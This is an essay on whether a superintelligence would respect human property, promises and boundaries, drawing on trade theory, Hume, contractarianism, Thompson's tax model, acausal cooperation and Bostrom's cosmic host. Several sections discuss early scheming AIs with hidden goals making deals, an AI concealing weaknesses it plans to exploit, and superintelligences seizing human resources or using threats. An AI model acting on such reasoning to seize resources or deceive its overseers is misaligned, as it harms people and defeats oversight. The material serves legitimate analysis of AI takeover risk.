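Some recent proposals are about deals with AIs that people can still control. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that have unwanted goals but little chance of seizing power, and that could help people stop more dangerous AIs later. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) discusses deals in which AIs promise to be safe and useful for a fixed period, such as 2026 to 2028. People would pay the AIs afterwards, but only if they could verify that the AIs had complied.

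How easily people can check an AI's promise depends largely on what it promises. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers three things that people might buy from an AI. It could reveal evidence of its own unwanted goals, which people could often check at once. It could do honest research, though people might need months or years to judge some of the work. Or it could promise not to seize power. That promise matters most to people, but it is the hardest of the three to check before relying on it, and checking afterwards would be too late. The AI might try to prove its good faith by revealing a weakness it had planned to exploit, but people would find it hard to tell whether it was hiding another.

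The AI also needs to be able to trust people. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people have a great deal of control over what AIs believe, so an AI can't easily tell whether an offer is real. In an interview for Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Redwood researcher Alexa Pan says that developers have a strong incentive to trick AIs into revealing unwanted goals. An AI that doubts it will be paid has less reason to do its part. People can reduce this problem by paying promptly in a form they can't take back, and by building a record of honest deals.

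*Honorable AI* proposes looking for a human-level AI so trustworthy that it would keep a promise even in extreme situations, and only then letting it become more powerful. A comment on the proposal points out that the AI's developers would probably still need to detect whether it was lying about the deal. That requires better ways to verify what an AI is like, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists several open technical problems that countries would have to solve before they could prove this to one another.

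Better verification could also make people worse off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents able to make credible commitments can use them for extortion as well as cooperation. In the earlier bargaining example, A threatened to destroy B's fallback even though A would lose 10 by doing so, and B might have doubted that A would go through with it. If A could prove that it would carry out the threat, B could no longer dismiss it.

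## What the norms offer a much weaker party

Being able to check a superintelligence's promises would help people only if it had some reason to promise them anything. Premise 5, that its norms would cover dealings with humans, assumes such a reason. David Hume described the main difficulty in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species living among us that can reason, but is so much weaker than we are in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. Hume thought our humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice, and they could keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

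Hume used "justice" mainly to mean the rules of property and promises. He thought people owe one another justice because these rules are useful, but only under certain conditions, which philosophers now call the circumstances of justice. Goods have to be scarce enough for people to compete over them, but not so scarce that obeying the rules means dying. After a shipwreck, for example, nobody does wrong by grabbing a plank without asking who owns it. People also have to be somewhat selfish, since perfectly generous people would have no use for property. And they have to be roughly equal in power, and Hume's creatures and humans are not.

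A superintelligence might make so many goods that property hardly mattered, just as nobody needs to own air. But if more matter and energy would always help it achieve its goal, both would still be scarce, and people would be competing with it for them from the same weak position as Hume's creatures.

Hume's creatures would still have a claim to gentle treatment, but that claim depends on sympathy, which Hume thought was part of human nature and which a superintelligence might lack. Gentle treatment also allows much that people would hate, just as a kind owner may feed a horse well for years and then sell it.

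### Outside the bargain

Contractarians, who derive morality from what self-interested agents would agree to, face the same problem with animals and some humans. A cow can't bargain, and some people are born with disabilities so severe that they can never work or defend themselves. A self-interested agent gains nothing from an agreement with them. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepted that they fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

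Some contractarians try to include people who can't contribute by appealing to the interests of those who can. Parents can refuse to join any agreement that leaves their disabled child unprotected. Anyone might also lose the ability to work after an accident, so even selfish people have reason to want some protection for those who can't. A superintelligence, however, has no human children and could not become human. Another powerful agent might care about people and insist on their protection, but people would then be protected roughly as a cat is when its owner would sue anyone who hurt it.

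Contractualists don't have this problem, because they ask what an agent could justify to those it affects. A severely disabled person's objection to a principle that would let him starve is as strong as anyone else's, and a trustee can state it for him if he can't. T. M. Scanlon was less certain that trustees should speak for animals, though he thought their pain gives us reasons in any case. Hume's creatures can reason, so they would clearly be included.

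A selfish agent has no reason to accept the contractualist standard, so a defender of the five premises has to show that people would still have something a superintelligence wanted.

### Gains from trade

Trade is the most common suggestion. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares dispute a version that the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall put forward in 2007. Hall argued that AIs would benefit from trading with people even after becoming much more productive than people at everything. He relied on the principle of comparative advantage, which economists credit to David Ricardo.

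Suppose an AI and a human can each spend an hour making computer chips or growing crops:

| | Chips per hour | Crops per hour |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 100 |
| **Human** | 1 | 4 |

The AI is better at both growing crops and making chips, but it gives up one chip for each crop it grows, while the human gives up only a quarter of a chip. Both gain if the human grows crops and trades them for chips at any rate between a quarter of a chip and one chip per crop. At half a chip per crop, an hour of growing crops earns the human 2 chips, instead of the 1 they could make in that time. The AI gets 4 crops for 2 chips, when growing them itself would have meant making 4 fewer chips.

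The AI saves 2 chips, which it could have made in 72 seconds. If arranging the sale takes more of its time than that, it does better to grow the crops itself.

People sometimes object that a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* replies that ants could be useful to us, if only by moving out of the way so that we didn't have to kill them, but we can't tell them this. People and AIs, however, can talk to each other. This is a good answer to the claim that a large difference in power makes trade impossible, but it doesn't show that the stronger side would prefer trade to its other options.

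### When taking pays better

Now suppose the AI could use the human's land to grow an extra 10 crops an hour. Trading with the human saves it 2 chips an hour, which are worth 2 crops to it. Even if the human gave it all 4 crops for nothing, it would get 6 fewer than by taking the land, so no price would make trade better for the AI.

This is consistent with Ricardo's principle, which compares trading with being self-sufficient. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that the principle applies when both sides own themselves and can refuse to trade. In Ricardo's original example, England and Portugal exchange cloth and wine. If England conquered Portugal, the English ruler would still want the Portuguese to do whatever they did most efficiently, but he would decide whether they benefited.

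People could also lose their land without anyone breaking the law. A human tenant who can grow only 4 crops an hour could be ruined, because the AI can easily outbid them for land that would yield it 10. A human who owns the land, with that ownership protected by law, could instead rent it to the AI for 7 crops an hour and live better than before. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that comparative advantage can preserve good jobs for people if something limits the total amount of AI. It therefore favours restricting data centres so that AI does not take up too much of the land and energy that people need.

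The same problem arises with energy. In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades one video for two hamburgers, both gain, and the AI saves 10 joules. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used.

Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to sunlight, in response to people who think that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up that fraction of the light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford it, but that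 doesn't give him a reason to pay. People could trade for the sunlight only if they could use it to make something worth more to the superintelligence than what it could make itself, which Yudkowsky thinks would be "rather odd".

This is a good reply to the claim that the size of the solar system would protect us, but it applies only to superintelligences that don't care about people at all. If a superintelligence would give up so little by leaving us the sunlight, it would need to care about us only very slightly to do it. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive could easily do so, but he doubts that anyone knows how to make one want to.

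### A proof about indifferent agents

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a mathematical version of the argument. They divide the universe into regions and imagine an agent that values the final state of each region separately and adds up the values. The agent can spend resources in one region to gain more resources, then use those in other regions. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

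Suppose people live in one of the regions. Let *u* be the most value that the agent could achieve in the other regions without taking any resources from the people's region. Let *v* be what it could achieve there with resources from the people's region, after repaying whatever it spent to get them. Let *d* be the difference between the best and worst states of the people's region, by the agent's standards. The agent's best plan always includes taking resources from the people's region if

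*v* > *u* + *d*

An indifferent agent has a *d* of 0, so it takes the resources if they are of any use to it elsewhere. If *u* is 100 and *v* is 103, an agent with a *d* of 2 will still take them. With a *d* of 5, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will take them.

Even if the agent cares about the region, it may want something different there from what people want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe of zeros and ones. The agent can destroy a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a zero into a one, and it wants as many ones as possible. If it is indifferent to the people's region, it destroys nearly every digit there to make ones elsewhere. If it cares about the region, it still leaves at most one zero there. People who liked a particular pattern of zeros and ones would lose it either way.

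The theorem follows fairly directly from its assumptions, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit. The agent always finds the best plan, and the model represents only crudely the danger that others might destroy the agent. They accept that a machine might find trade the easiest way to get resources from people if it weren't much more powerful than humanity. What matters in practice is whether taking the resources would use up more than it gained, which they doubt, since a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly 100 million joules in living matter.

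### What happened to the horses

People who doubt that comparative advantage will protect human workers often point to horses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* reports that the number of horses has fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890, and by 90% in Europe. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage over engines in some work. But if a horse does £3 worth of work a day and eats £4 worth of hay, its owner has no financial reason to keep it. More generally, according to the article, comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not how much anyone earns.

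Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons to expect people to do better than horses did. Engines were better than horses by about the same margin at all their work, but AIs will be far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. An AI might replace a thousand software engineers but only two economists, so people could specialise in the work where its advantage is smaller. People can also use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. And people will own the AIs and spend much of the income on goods and services that other people provide, as they do now on restaurants and healthcare.

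These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary automation will make people as redundant as horses, but they are much less reassuring about a superintelligence. Tabarrok's last reason assumes that people own the AIs, but perhaps nobody would own or control a superintelligence. He also acknowledges that specialising won't necessarily raise wages, because the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises. And his reply is about what people could earn in a market, while the horses' more basic problem was that they didn't own themselves. When their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them, their owners could decide what to do with them.

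### The cost of taking

A superintelligence may still leave people alone if it would lose more than it gained by taking what they have. In the land example, the AI gets 8 more crops an hour by seizure than by trade. If it lost 8,000 crops in a single fight, it would make up the loss in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If people kept resisting and it had to use 9 crops an hour on guards, it would never make up the loss. People are therefore safer if they can keep inflicting such losses indefinitely. But a superintelligence that foresaw this would have reason to look for a way to end their resistance at once.

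Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even an agent that people could neither punish nor escape might choose not to take everything. If it robs people of all they have, they will produce less in future. If it takes only part of their output each year, as a tax, they will have a reason to keep working. Let *S* be what it gets by stealing everything this year, *s* what it then gets in each later year, and *T* what it gets each year from the tax. If *w* is again the weight it gives to the next year, it does better to tax when

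*w* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the threshold is 0.5. At a weight of 0.9, taxing is worth 60 in total and stealing is worth 28. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it could keep backup copies of itself and would not age.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a superintelligence that people can't punish, that they can't escape, and that doesn't care about the long run. But the model also assumes that *s* is smaller than *T*, so the agent gets less in later years after robbing people than it would have by taxing them. This is plausible for a warlord who needs peasants to work the fields, but a superintelligence might replace the people with machines and get more from the land than before. If *s* is 7, stealing is worth 73 at a weight of 0.9, compared with 60 for taxing, and a more patient agent has even more reason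 to steal. Thompson replies that people would still have a comparative advantage in simple work, which would free the superintelligence for harder problems. But this is true only if it couldn't build something that did the simple work using fewer resources than people do.

The paper also considers an agent that will have only one chance to take what people have. If people make only enough to live on, there is little to steal, and an agent that wants more may have to pay them in advance. Thompson adapts the idea from a study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The argument is ingenious, but it works only if people are still the best available producers and the agent can't force them to work.

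Even where Thompson's argument succeeds, people might not be very happy with the result, because those who pay the tax get nothing in return. Thompson accepts that slavery fits the model, and argues that a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these made the slaves more productive. This arrangement would avoid extinction, but it would not be a compromise.

Biology provides better examples of mutual benefit between unequal parties. Small fish called cleaner wrasse swim into the mouths of much larger fish to eat parasites. The larger fish could swallow them, but usually gains more from letting them work. This kind of cooperation between species, called mutualism, does not require kinship, sympathy or equal strength, but the weaker side must provide something that the stronger side can't get more easily elsewhere. Clover feeds bacteria in its roots in return for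 nitrogen, but it grows fewer of the nodules that house them when the soil is already rich in nitrogen. A superintelligence could similarly provide less for people once its machines could do their work.

### Rights to trade and rights to gentleness

Salib and Goldstein recommend giving AIs trading rights and reject a simpler plan to give them a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. They argue that AIs could not rely on people to keep honouring this right as AIs became more capable. The right would also benefit AIs only at people's expense, so it would create nothing that both sides wanted to preserve. In an earlier abstract of the article, they compare this kind of right to some animals' protection from needless harm and predict that it would have little effect.

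The argument is at least as worrying when the superintelligence is the stronger party. The superintelligence might grant people a right not to be harmed, but if it got nothing in return, people would have little assurance that the right would last. They would be in much the same position as Hume's creatures, who depend on gentle treatment.

Salib and Goldstein argue for giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. They point out that corporations already have these rights, although they aren't human and often pursue goals that other people don't share. They also suggest that trade may help explain why countries that depend on one another economically are less likely to go to war. Their argument requires people to have something to sell. They expect people to stay better than AIs at some valuable activities for a while, and to keep a comparative advantage for longer.

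A reader asked Salib and Goldstein whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. They replied that much would depend on whether people kept an advantage in producing some goods. But people might keep a comparative advantage and still become poor, as the tenant in the land example would. Owning the land would protect people better than being able to work it, as long as they didn't sell it. A law that gave AIs property rights might therefore also need to stop people from selling the property they depend on, and someone would have to enforce that law against buyers far more capable than any court.

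### Treaties, slavery and animals

The history of relations between strong and weak peoples gives the trade argument some support. For much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, European traders in North America relied on Native hunters for furs and deerskins, and rival empires wanted Native allies, so Native nations could often bargain effectively. Their position weakened as the rivalry between empires faded and settlers became more numerous and came to want the land more than anything its inhabitants could sell.

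In a particularly clear case, the United States kept its promise to the Sioux about the Black Hills of South Dakota for only a few years after the balance of power and the value of the land had changed. In 1868, after Lakota fighters and their allies had forced the United States to abandon a line of forts, it signed a treaty that recognised the hills as Sioux land and required three-quarters of the adult men to sign any later transfer. An army expedition reported gold there in 1874. Three years later Congress took the hills, although only about a tenth of the men had signed. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

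Hume wrote that Europeans' superiority tempted them to see their relation to Native Americans as roughly that of humans to his imagined creatures, and that they gave up justice and even humanity in dealing with them. So the gentle treatment that he thought the weak could still claim was not reliable either, even though Europeans were capable of sympathy and were dealing with other human beings.

The abolition of slavery is the best historical evidence on the other side. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. Hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions on behalf of enslaved people whom most of them would never meet. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. It is hard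 to explain Britain's willingness to bear that cost as a response to the bargaining power of the enslaved.

Enslaved people did have some power, though. They overthrew slavery in what became Haiti, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not last. When Britain abolished slavery, the government paid £20 million in compensation to the slave-owners, who had the power to obstruct abolition, and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

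Animals have no bargaining power, so laws that protect them are stronger evidence that concern can extend beyond self-interest. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep in 1822, and many countries now have much broader laws. Yet people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many after lives that would horrify us if the animals were dogs. People seem most willing to protect animals when doing so requires little sacrifice. If a superintelligence treated us as we treat animals, how we fared might depend on whether it saw us more as pets or as livestock.

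Abolition and animal protection show that a stronger group can extend its norms to those who can't demand it, which counts in favour of premise 5. But the people who extended them already felt sympathy for others, and abolitionists could appeal to an obvious likeness between themselves and the enslaved. The change also took centuries, and a conquered people can benefit from its conquerors' later remorse only if some of its members are still alive by then.

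### Who counts as a member

Hutchins's essays develop one of the fullest versions of the argument. *Morality as Cooperation Part III* describes seven ways in which the reasoning could fail. There might be only one powerful agent, or agents might split into groups that deal mostly with their own members. Some members might become too strong for the rest, or the government that restrains them might itself become too strong. Members might also become self-sufficient, lack empathy, or exclude others from the group.

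Hutchins observes that a murderer can't directly take over a victim's ability to work. But a country that conquers another gains its land, factories and resources, so it can grow stronger by force. Hutchins thinks an AI would be more like a country than a person in this respect, because it could take over computers and use them itself.

Human societies deal with unequal power partly by reserving the use of force for the state, taxing the rich more heavily and giving each citizen one vote. But these measures require a government that can control society's strongest members. If a superintelligence were stronger than the government, it would obey only when it chose to. If the government were a superintelligence, people would face the old problem of restraining their rulers, but without the threat of revolt, which has sometimes restrained human rulers.

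The argument is also weaker for a party that can support itself. Nearly everyone needs other people to live well, but a country can cut itself off and survive, as Japan largely did under the Tokugawa shoguns. Hutchins expects AIs to cooperate with people for as long as they need us for work such as maintaining data centres. If people's share of the economy became too small, the danger would rise sharply. AIs could also exchange information with one another far faster than with us, so they might deal mostly with other AIs even before they could do without people.

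Hutchins doesn't settle who belongs to the group. Suppose a society of superintelligences considers a rule that lets its members take land from humans, and applies the Kantian test by imagining that every member does so. If humans are members, the rule fails, because it lets some members ruin others. If they aren't, it may pass, since every member can take land from humans without harming any other member. The test can't determine which group to use.

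Hutchins would like the group to be as large as practical, but admits to having no argument for this from first principles. Appealing to the good of the group doesn't help, because including animals would be better for the animals but might not be better for people. A society of superintelligences could say the same about including us.

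## Whether powerful agents would hold one another to such norms

The possibility that a society of superintelligences would leave people out of its rules presupposes that such a society would exist and have rules. Premise 3 is that a superintelligence would face problems much like those that human norms solve. This is hard to believe of a singleton but more plausible in a multipolar world, where powerful agents could hurt or help one another.

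### Reasons to avoid a war

Suppose two equally strong superintelligences, A and B, want the same 100 galaxies, and a war would destroy 20 of them. Each has an even chance of winning the other 80, so each can expect 40 from fighting. Any division that gives each more than 40 is better for both than war. If A would win nine times in ten, it can expect 72 from a war and B can expect 8. Both can still gain from peace, but only if A gets between 72 and 92. People could hardly damage A and would never win, so A could expect nearly all 100 from a war with them.

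Agents that would gain from peace sometimes fight anyway. Suppose winning a war is worth 80, and A and B are equally strong now, but B knows that A will have a 90% chance of winning next year. B can expect 40 if it attacks now, but may have to settle for little more than 8 if it waits. A could promise to keep to an even split, but B would need to be sure that A would keep its promise. Superintelligences that could inspect each other's workings might be better than human governments at making such promises credible. But if one of them improved itself fast enough, it might overtake the other before they had agreed on anything, leaving a single dominant agent, or singleton.

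A multipolar world could also end peacefully if the rivals built a single successor that served an agreed mixture of their goals. This successor would have no rivals, but it would keep to the compromise because its makers had built it in. People would get a share only if one of the negotiators wanted them to have one.

If the rivals stayed separate, they would need some way to divide work and resources. *epistle to the successor*, an open letter to a future AI, suggests that powerful agents may keep using some kind of market, although they would probably invent something better. Markets depend on property and contracts, so this possibility is a reason to expect norms about both to last.

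Human powers have often made such rules at other people's expense. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments agreed on rules for claiming territory on the coasts of Africa, partly to avoid conflicts with one another. No ruler from the lands they were dividing took part. Native nations in North America did better while rival empires wanted their help. Similarly, people might do better while superintelligences still compete for their help than after the superintelligences have learned to cooperate.

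### Trade between different values

Powerful agents might gain from trading with each other as well as from keeping the peace. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers what groups with different moral views could gain from such trades. In one example, most people want a good society by ordinary standards, while a smaller group wants as much wellbeing as possible anywhere in the universe. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, each gets nearly everything it wants.

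Suppose two agents, A and B, are dividing 100 galaxies. A gets 90 points from using the Milky Way and 10 from all the others together, while B gets 1 point from each galaxy. If they divide every galaxy in half, each gets 50 points. If A takes the Milky Way and B takes the rest, A gets 90 and B gets 99.

Now suppose that A also gets 1 point from each galaxy, wherever it is, and that A and B want to use the galaxies for different things. Both then value resources linearly, so the hundredth galaxy is worth as much to them as the first. An even division gives each 50 points, and any division that gives A 51 leaves B with 49.

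Linear agents can still both gain if they find a use for the galaxies that they both value, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. If A wants happiness and B wants wisdom, they could create beings who are both happy and wise. If each agent valued a galaxy full of such beings at 0.8 points, filling all 100 galaxies would give each of them 80 points. At 0.4 points per galaxy, each would get only 40, and they would do better to divide the galaxies. Forethought thinks good hybrids are unlikely for linear agents, because each side's best use for a galaxy is probably very specific. Agents with similar interests may have less to trade. Two groups that worship different gods both want temples, but neither wants a temple to both gods, so each might find it easier to deal with a group that cares about nature.

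Agents with linear values also have less reason to avoid a gamble. Suppose two sides have even odds of winning a war that destroys nothing and gives the winner all 100 galaxies. If each side values galaxies at the square root of their number, winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 0, so the war is worth 5 on average. Half the galaxies for certain is worth about 7.1, so both sides prefer the split. But if both value galaxies linearly, the war and the even split are each worth 50, and only the damage that a real war would do gives them a reason to prefer peace.

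Human norms of compromise developed among creatures whose most urgent needs can be satisfied. Two hungry people usually do better to share a meal than to toss a coin for it. A superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible never has enough. Forethought suggests that wealth could make people more like this. Once someone has all the comfort they want, they spend the rest on whichever desire is hardest to satisfy, which might be helping others or building shrines to themselves. Compromise could therefore be easier to reach before everyone becomes extremely rich.

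Trade of this kind could protect people with nothing to trade, even if only one superintelligence cared about them. Forethought notes that a minority who care about the welfare of digital beings could offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating those beings better, provided the majority had to give up little. Similarly, a single superintelligence that cared about people could compensate its rivals for leaving the Earth alone. If the rivals wanted only the sunlight that reaches the Earth, they would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

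### How threats could undo the gains

If a powerful agent cared about people, that would also make them useful as hostages. Suppose agent A cares about people, agent B doesn't, and each has 50 galaxies. B can use one galaxy to harm people, which A would consider as bad as losing 30 galaxies. B threatens to do it unless A hands over 20.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 50 | 50 |
| A pays | 30 | 70 |
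| A refuses and B carries out the threat | 20 | 49 |

If A believes the threat, giving in is the better choice. A could try to prevent such threats by committing itself never to give in, since B loses a galaxy each time it carries out a threat. But B could commit itself to carrying out every threat. If each made its commitment before learning of the other's, B would harm people and neither agent would gain.

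Forethought describes a similar case, in which Alice threatens to mistreat animals because Bob cares about them. It warns that carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future even if agents used only a small share of their resources to do it, because some harms may take far fewer resources to cause than equally large benefits. Agents with good values might also be less willing to make threats, and so lose most of what they have to agents that do. Forethought admits that it has not studied threats in much depth, and the size of the danger is very uncertain.

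A norm against threats would help, but not every powerful agent would want one, since those that are good at extortion would lose from it. Forethought doubts that a legal system able to prevent threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. Superintelligences might therefore keep all their agreements with one another and still use threats to get better terms.

### Partners that a singleton could never meet

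Even a singleton may share the universe with agents it can't reach. If it could cooperate with them, premise 3 might also be true of a singleton. Philosophers call this acausal cooperation. The agents cannot interact, but each can reason about how the others would decide. It extends superrationality, the idea that two players who think alike should cooperate because they will probably make the same choice.

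Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* begins with a game for 20 players who can't communicate. Each can either add $2 to the winnings of every other player or add $5 to their own. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by taking the money. But each player gets $38 if everyone gives and only $5 if everyone takes. When players think alike, one player's decision to give is evidence that the others will give too. Giving is the better choice if this evidence raises the probability of each other player giving by more than about 13 percentage points (5/38).

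Oesterheld then applies this reasoning to the universe as a whole.

1. The universe is probably large enough to contain many agents we can never reach, including some who think about such choices as we do.
2. Some of these agents care about what happens here, and some of us care about what happens where they are.
3. Each side can sometimes do a great deal for the other's values at little cost to its own.
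4. If we do this, it is more likely that agents who think like us are doing it too.
5. We should therefore expect to achieve more of what we want by helping.

Someone who wants only to reduce suffering might live in a world where hardly any is left. They could remove a little more, which is worth 1 to them, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere. An art lover in a distant world with plenty of both art and misery could relieve the misery with little effort. If each helps the other, both are better off by their own standards, even though neither will ever hear from the other.

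The argument works only if the agents' decisions are correlated. If two agents each have an 80% chance of making the same choice as the other, helping is worthwhile when the recipient gains more than 1/(0.8 − 0.2), or about 1.7, times what the helper gives up. If the chance is 51%, the recipient must gain more than 50 times as much. Nobody knows how strongly a superintelligence's decisions would correlate with those of minds on other worlds. The argument also depends on a disputed view of rational choice, because an agent that counts only what its actions cause will see no reason to help.

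### The strong, the weak and the stronger still

Oesterheld's reasoning applies even when the agent that receives help can't repay it, which makes it especially relevant to people. Suppose each player in a long line can either keep $2 or give $5 to the player behind them, who can never return the favour. A player who doesn't know their place in the line probably has someone in front who is making the same choice for the same reasons. A player who decides to give can therefore expect to receive $5 as well.

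In Oesterheld's version with civilisations, one civilisation discovers a much weaker one, and its advisers recommend destroying the weaker one and taking its resources. But the stronger civilisation doesn't know whether it will one day meet an even stronger one. Sparing the weaker civilisation is evidence that stronger civilisations, reasoning in the same way, will spare it in turn. Few other arguments from self-interest come so close to protecting creatures like those Hume imagined, who could never make us feel the effects of their resentment.

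The argument fails if everyone knows their position in the line. The first player has nobody in front and gains nothing by giving. The second player therefore expects nothing from the first and also keeps the $2. The same reasoning applies to every later player. Oesterheld points out that the players would do better if they committed to giving before they learned their positions. But a superintelligence that was already sure nothing stronger could ever reach it would have no selfish reason to make that commitment.

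It is also unclear whether people would qualify for protection. Oesterheld argues that an agent can safely exclude anyone who doesn't cooperate superrationally, because other superrational agents could not use that rule to exclude it. Most people have never considered this kind of reasoning, and our treatment of farm animals does not suggest that we follow it. Oesterheld thinks stricter exclusions would be risky, since an agent that chose its criteria arbitrarily should expect stronger agents to do the same. That risk might persuade a cautious superintelligence to include people, but it does not show that people cooperate superrationally.

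Even if the reasoning behind acausal cooperation is sound, it does not favour kindness. Oesterheld imagines the same game played by sadists, whose prize is time to torture a slave. By cooperating they get more torture in total, and the slaves have no say because they aren't players. Acausal cooperation would help agents get what they want, whatever that is, so it would resemble human morality only if enough of them wanted roughly what decent people want.

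Oesterheld also thinks superrationality matters little between agents on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own decisions provide. If a superintelligence could predict what people would do by studying them, it would learn almost nothing more about them from its own choice. Any acausal reason for it to treat people well would then have to come from agents elsewhere.

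### Norms about boundaries

Bargaining separately with every distant civilisation would be extremely difficult. In a related idea, acausal normalcy, a civilisation could instead work out which norms nearly all the others would accept and follow those, without needing to simulate the others in detail. Two FairBots can each prove that the other will cooperate, and two civilisations might use similar reasoning to establish that they would both support a norm. The norm would have to be simple and prominent enough for very different minds to think of it independently.

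Powerful agents might plausibly hold one another to norms about boundaries. Almost anything that survives for long has some way of separating itself from its surroundings, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin, a family's fence or a country's border. Many kinds of agent could therefore understand a rule against crossing a boundary without consent, and most would want others to follow it. Under such a rule, an alien civilisation would ask before visiting the Earth. The human norm against entering a stranger's house uninvited is a local example. A superintelligence might discover the rule for itself, but knowing the rule wouldn't ensure that it obeyed, just as it doesn't for humans.

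Critics doubt that distant civilisations would settle on norms, since they could instead combine all their goals into one and pursue that. But they would first have to choose a rule for combining them, such as the utilitarian sum or Nash's product, and an agent with enormously strong desires would prefer the sum. They would therefore need some norms about how far one party may override another before they could combine their goals.

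A more serious objection is that many boundaries on Earth survive because crossing them is risky. People respect a border with soldiers behind it, but they don't ask bacteria for consent before washing their hands. Superintelligences could agree to respect one another's boundaries and ignore ours, as we ignore those of bacteria. A commenter in the forum discussion *acausal normalcy* suggests that the cooperating parties are those who honestly try to work out the norms and keep them. People could perhaps join on those terms, but a society that admitted only agents able to contribute something would exclude them.

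A rule about boundaries might not protect people enough, even if it covered them. A superintelligence could leave every body, house and country alone and still collect the sunlight before it reached the Earth. That would cross a boundary only if the sunlight belonged to us, and the rule doesn't specify whether it does.

### Older and greater powers

A superintelligence might be the strongest agent on Earth but still a newcomer in the universe. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), a draft in outline form, argues that it may have reason to follow norms that others have already established.

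1. There is probably a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences carry the most weight at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations, of whoever is running the universe as a simulation, or of a god.
2. The host may care about places it doesn't directly control, including ours.
3. Its members may have developed shared norms, by dealing with one another, by predicting one another's choices, or by coming to want the same things.
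4. A new superintelligence would have prudential reasons to respect these norms, since the host might affect its interests, and perhaps moral reasons as well.
5. We should therefore try to build a superintelligence that would be a good cosmic citizen.

Bostrom illustrates the moral reasons for following such norms with a sleeping compartment on a train, where all the other passengers want the window open. You may have reason to leave it open even if they couldn't stop you from closing it. People would want this kind of restraint from a superintelligence. Bostrom expects superintelligences to follow the norms insofar as the reasons are prudential, but he thinks that whether they act on the moral reasons may depend on whether they have moral motivations of their own.

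A good cosmic citizen would be cooperative, modest and law-abiding, which sounds much like a good human citizen. Yet Bostrom says very little about what the norms would require, and human interests might count for almost nothing under them. He mentions several possible ways of weighing interests, such as one vote for each person, one for each civilisation, one for each joule of available energy, or more votes for the more powerful. On a planet with a few superintelligences, eight billion people would have a strong voice if votes went to each person, but hardly any if votes depended on energy or power. Bostrom thinks we should not insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us.

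The host also wouldn't necessarily prefer an AI that shares human values. Bostrom suggests that it might care most about whether a new AI is cooperative and easily satisfied. Human values do fairly well by this standard, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. But the host might consist mostly of AIs that didn't end up with the values their makers intended. If such failures tend to produce the same goal everywhere, the host might prefer that we fail too, since our AI would then share that goal.

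Distance would also make cosmic norms hard to enforce. If a superintelligence broke an agreement, a neighbour 1,000 light years away would learn of it 1,000 years later, and any response would take at least another 1,000 years to arrive. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, cooperation required each player to give the next round at least half the weight of the present one. An agent that gave each year 99.9% of the weight of the year before would give a response 2,000 years away about 14% of the weight of an immediate one. At 99.99% a year, it would give it about 82%, so the threat of a response would deter only extremely patient agents.

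Neighbours could also observe an agent's conduct at its borders far more easily than deep inside its territory. The norms that lasted might therefore restrict expansion and attack but leave each agent free to treat the inhabitants of its own region, including humans, as it liked. Human governments have long had a similar norm, and many have respected their neighbours' borders while persecuting their own subjects.

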